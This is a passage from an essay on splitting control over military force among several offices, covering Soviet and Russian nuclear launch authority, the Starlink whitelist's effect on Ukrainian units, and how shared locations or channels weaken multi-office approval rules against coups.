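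The Soviet Union divided control over launch differently in 1991. By Blair's account of the later Russian system, the president, the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff could give permission to launch, which resembles the any-one-of-three rule. A launch also required codes from the General Staff, whose chief was one of the three who could give permission. If Boldyrev was right that nothing worked without the president's terminal, both the president and the KGB officer who could unplug it were able to veto a launch.

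The Starlink whitelist shows how needing approval from even friendly offices can leave troops without communications. Before a Ukrainian unit could use a terminal, its ministry had to verify it and SpaceX had to add it to the list. At first the list was updated only once a day, and Fedorov told users who had applied but had no signal to wait, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*. One Ukrainian officer said the shutdown left two of her combat positions without communications until her unit found another system.

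The figures in the table also apply only if plotters capture each office separately, but offices in the same city are likely to be captured together. If one attack takes two of them in 10% of coups, the two-of-three rule gives plotters the same chance as a single office would. The offices also need separate links to the force. If three leaders send their renewals through one security service or one company's satellites, whoever controls that channel can block all three.
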